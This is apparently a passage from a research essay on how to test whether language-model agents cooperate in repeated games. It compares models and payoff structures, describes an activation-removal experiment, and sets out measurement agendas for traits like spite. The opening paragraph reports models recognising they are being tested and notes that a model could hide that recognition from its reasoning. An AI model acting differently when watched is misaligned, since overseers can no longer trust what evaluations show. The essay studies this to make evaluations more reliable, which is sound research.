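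Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model read the reasoning of ten of their models for signs of such recognition, and it found them in 0.34% of cases. The low rate is reassuring, but this check would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Finally, an agent may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its goals. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that such cooperation could falsely reassure people, since it may disappear as models improve. In Cobben and colleagues' results, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, reached the best outcome 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the far more capable GPT-5.2. Llama's rate fell by at least 15 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken once the stories included numbers. The model may have overlooked what it could gain by defecting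 until it saw the numbers, but the numbers might also have led it to treat the story as a game. To separate these explanations, one could ask the model which action has the higher payoff before asking what it would do.

### Change the payoffs, then change the agent

A practical way to find out whether a result comes from the game or from the players is to change the payoffs while keeping the agent fixed, and then change the agent while keeping the payoffs fixed. Lorè and colleagues' experiment did both. They used the same four numbers in all four games and only rearranged them, and every model played every game. The table shows how many percentage points messages took off the rate at which agents switched actions:

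| | Qwen | Granite | Gemma | Falcon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 72.1 | 71.6 | 22.6 | 16.8 | 45.8 |
| Snowdrift | 86.9 | 79.3 | 28.0 | 12.2 | 51.6 |
| Stag Hunt | 83.2 | 65.8 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 38.7 |
| Harmony | 90.5 | 77.2 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 43.5 |
| Average | 83.2 | 73.5 | 14.5 | 8.3 | 44.9 |

The size of the effect depends mostly on the model, since the averages differ by up to 75 points between models but by at most 13 between games. Payoffs still matter for Gemma and Falcon, because messages steadied their play more in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift than in the other two games.

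Lorè and colleagues also removed one component of Qwen's internal activity in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They had found this component by comparing Qwen's responses to cooperative and self-interested messages. Removing it at one layer of the network raised Qwen's switching rate from 6% to 70% with the payoffs unchanged. They didn't remove random components for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to this one.

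The most useful payoff changes are those for which theories make different predictions. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, raising the payoff for cooperating against a defector from 0 to 12 would leave the 35% condition for a cooperative equilibrium unchanged, because that payoff doesn't appear in it. But if players consider only grim trigger and constant defection, they would need to be only 10% sure, instead of 27%, that their partner will play grim trigger before choosing it themselves. If cooperation rose, this lower risk could explain the change, but the existence of a cooperative equilibrium couldn't. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) explains the results of its experiments on people with a model in which this payoff affects cooperation even when players can talk, because talk reduces their uncertainty about each other without removing it.

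It also helps to make changes that shouldn't affect behaviour, such as renaming the actions or multiplying every payoff by ten. If they do, the agent is responding to something other than the structure of the game.

When several models react in the same way, the cause may be the structure of the game or a habit the models share. Chupilkin supports his conclusions by showing that the pattern remains when any one of his four models is removed. This guards against one unusual model, but not against a habit that all four share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a structural cause would make all four models show some pattern, and that without one each model would show it with probability 1/2. If the models are independent, all four would show it by chance only 1/16 of the time, so seeing it in all four multiplies the odds of a structural cause by 16. If the models have learned from the same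 texts and would all show the pattern together or not at all, seeing it in all four multiplies the odds by only 2, the same as seeing it in one model.

Agreement between people and programs that were not trained on human writing is better evidence of a structural cause than agreement between two language models would be. Anwar and Georgalos describe work by Kasberger, Martin, Normann and Werner on simple programs that learn the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by trial and error. The chance of another round and the reward for cooperation affected how much both the programs and people cooperated, although the two groups used different strategies. In an earlier version of that work, two agents based on GPT-3.5 cooperated at high rates, largely regardless of either factor.

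### Agents that no theorem describes

Theorems can't replace experiments, because real agents may never fully meet the theorems' assumptions. The people who defected against GPT-5.2 gave up money, and the models that followed a mediator into dominated actions weren't strategic players of the stated game, so a theorem about strategic agents can't be used to predict what they will do. Someone deploying a particular model needs to know how it behaves, including when it makes mistakes.

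The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests studying one property of an agent at a time, such as whether it keeps commitments that are no longer in its interest. Researchers would find out how the property affects interactions and, separately, which agents have it. They could then use simulated games to test the resulting predictions. For example, they could measure how readily a model returns to cooperating after another player defects, predict how its games with people will go, and then run those games.

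Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* sets out similar plans for the Center on Long-Term Risk, focusing on traits such as spite and a tendency to escalate conflicts. She proposes checking whether small changes in wording alter a result, whether different ways of measuring the same trait agree, and whether findings hold for models of different sizes. Some of the center's experiments also deliberately change the agent. In one, researchers train a model to be rational and selfish in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, then test whether it cooperates in games where cooperation would serve its interests.

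Taylor is unsure how much of this will transfer to far more advanced systems, and expects much of the benefit to come from learning how to measure such traits. Nobody can yet simulate a conflict between powerful AI systems realistically enough to check whether the measurements predict what would happen in one.
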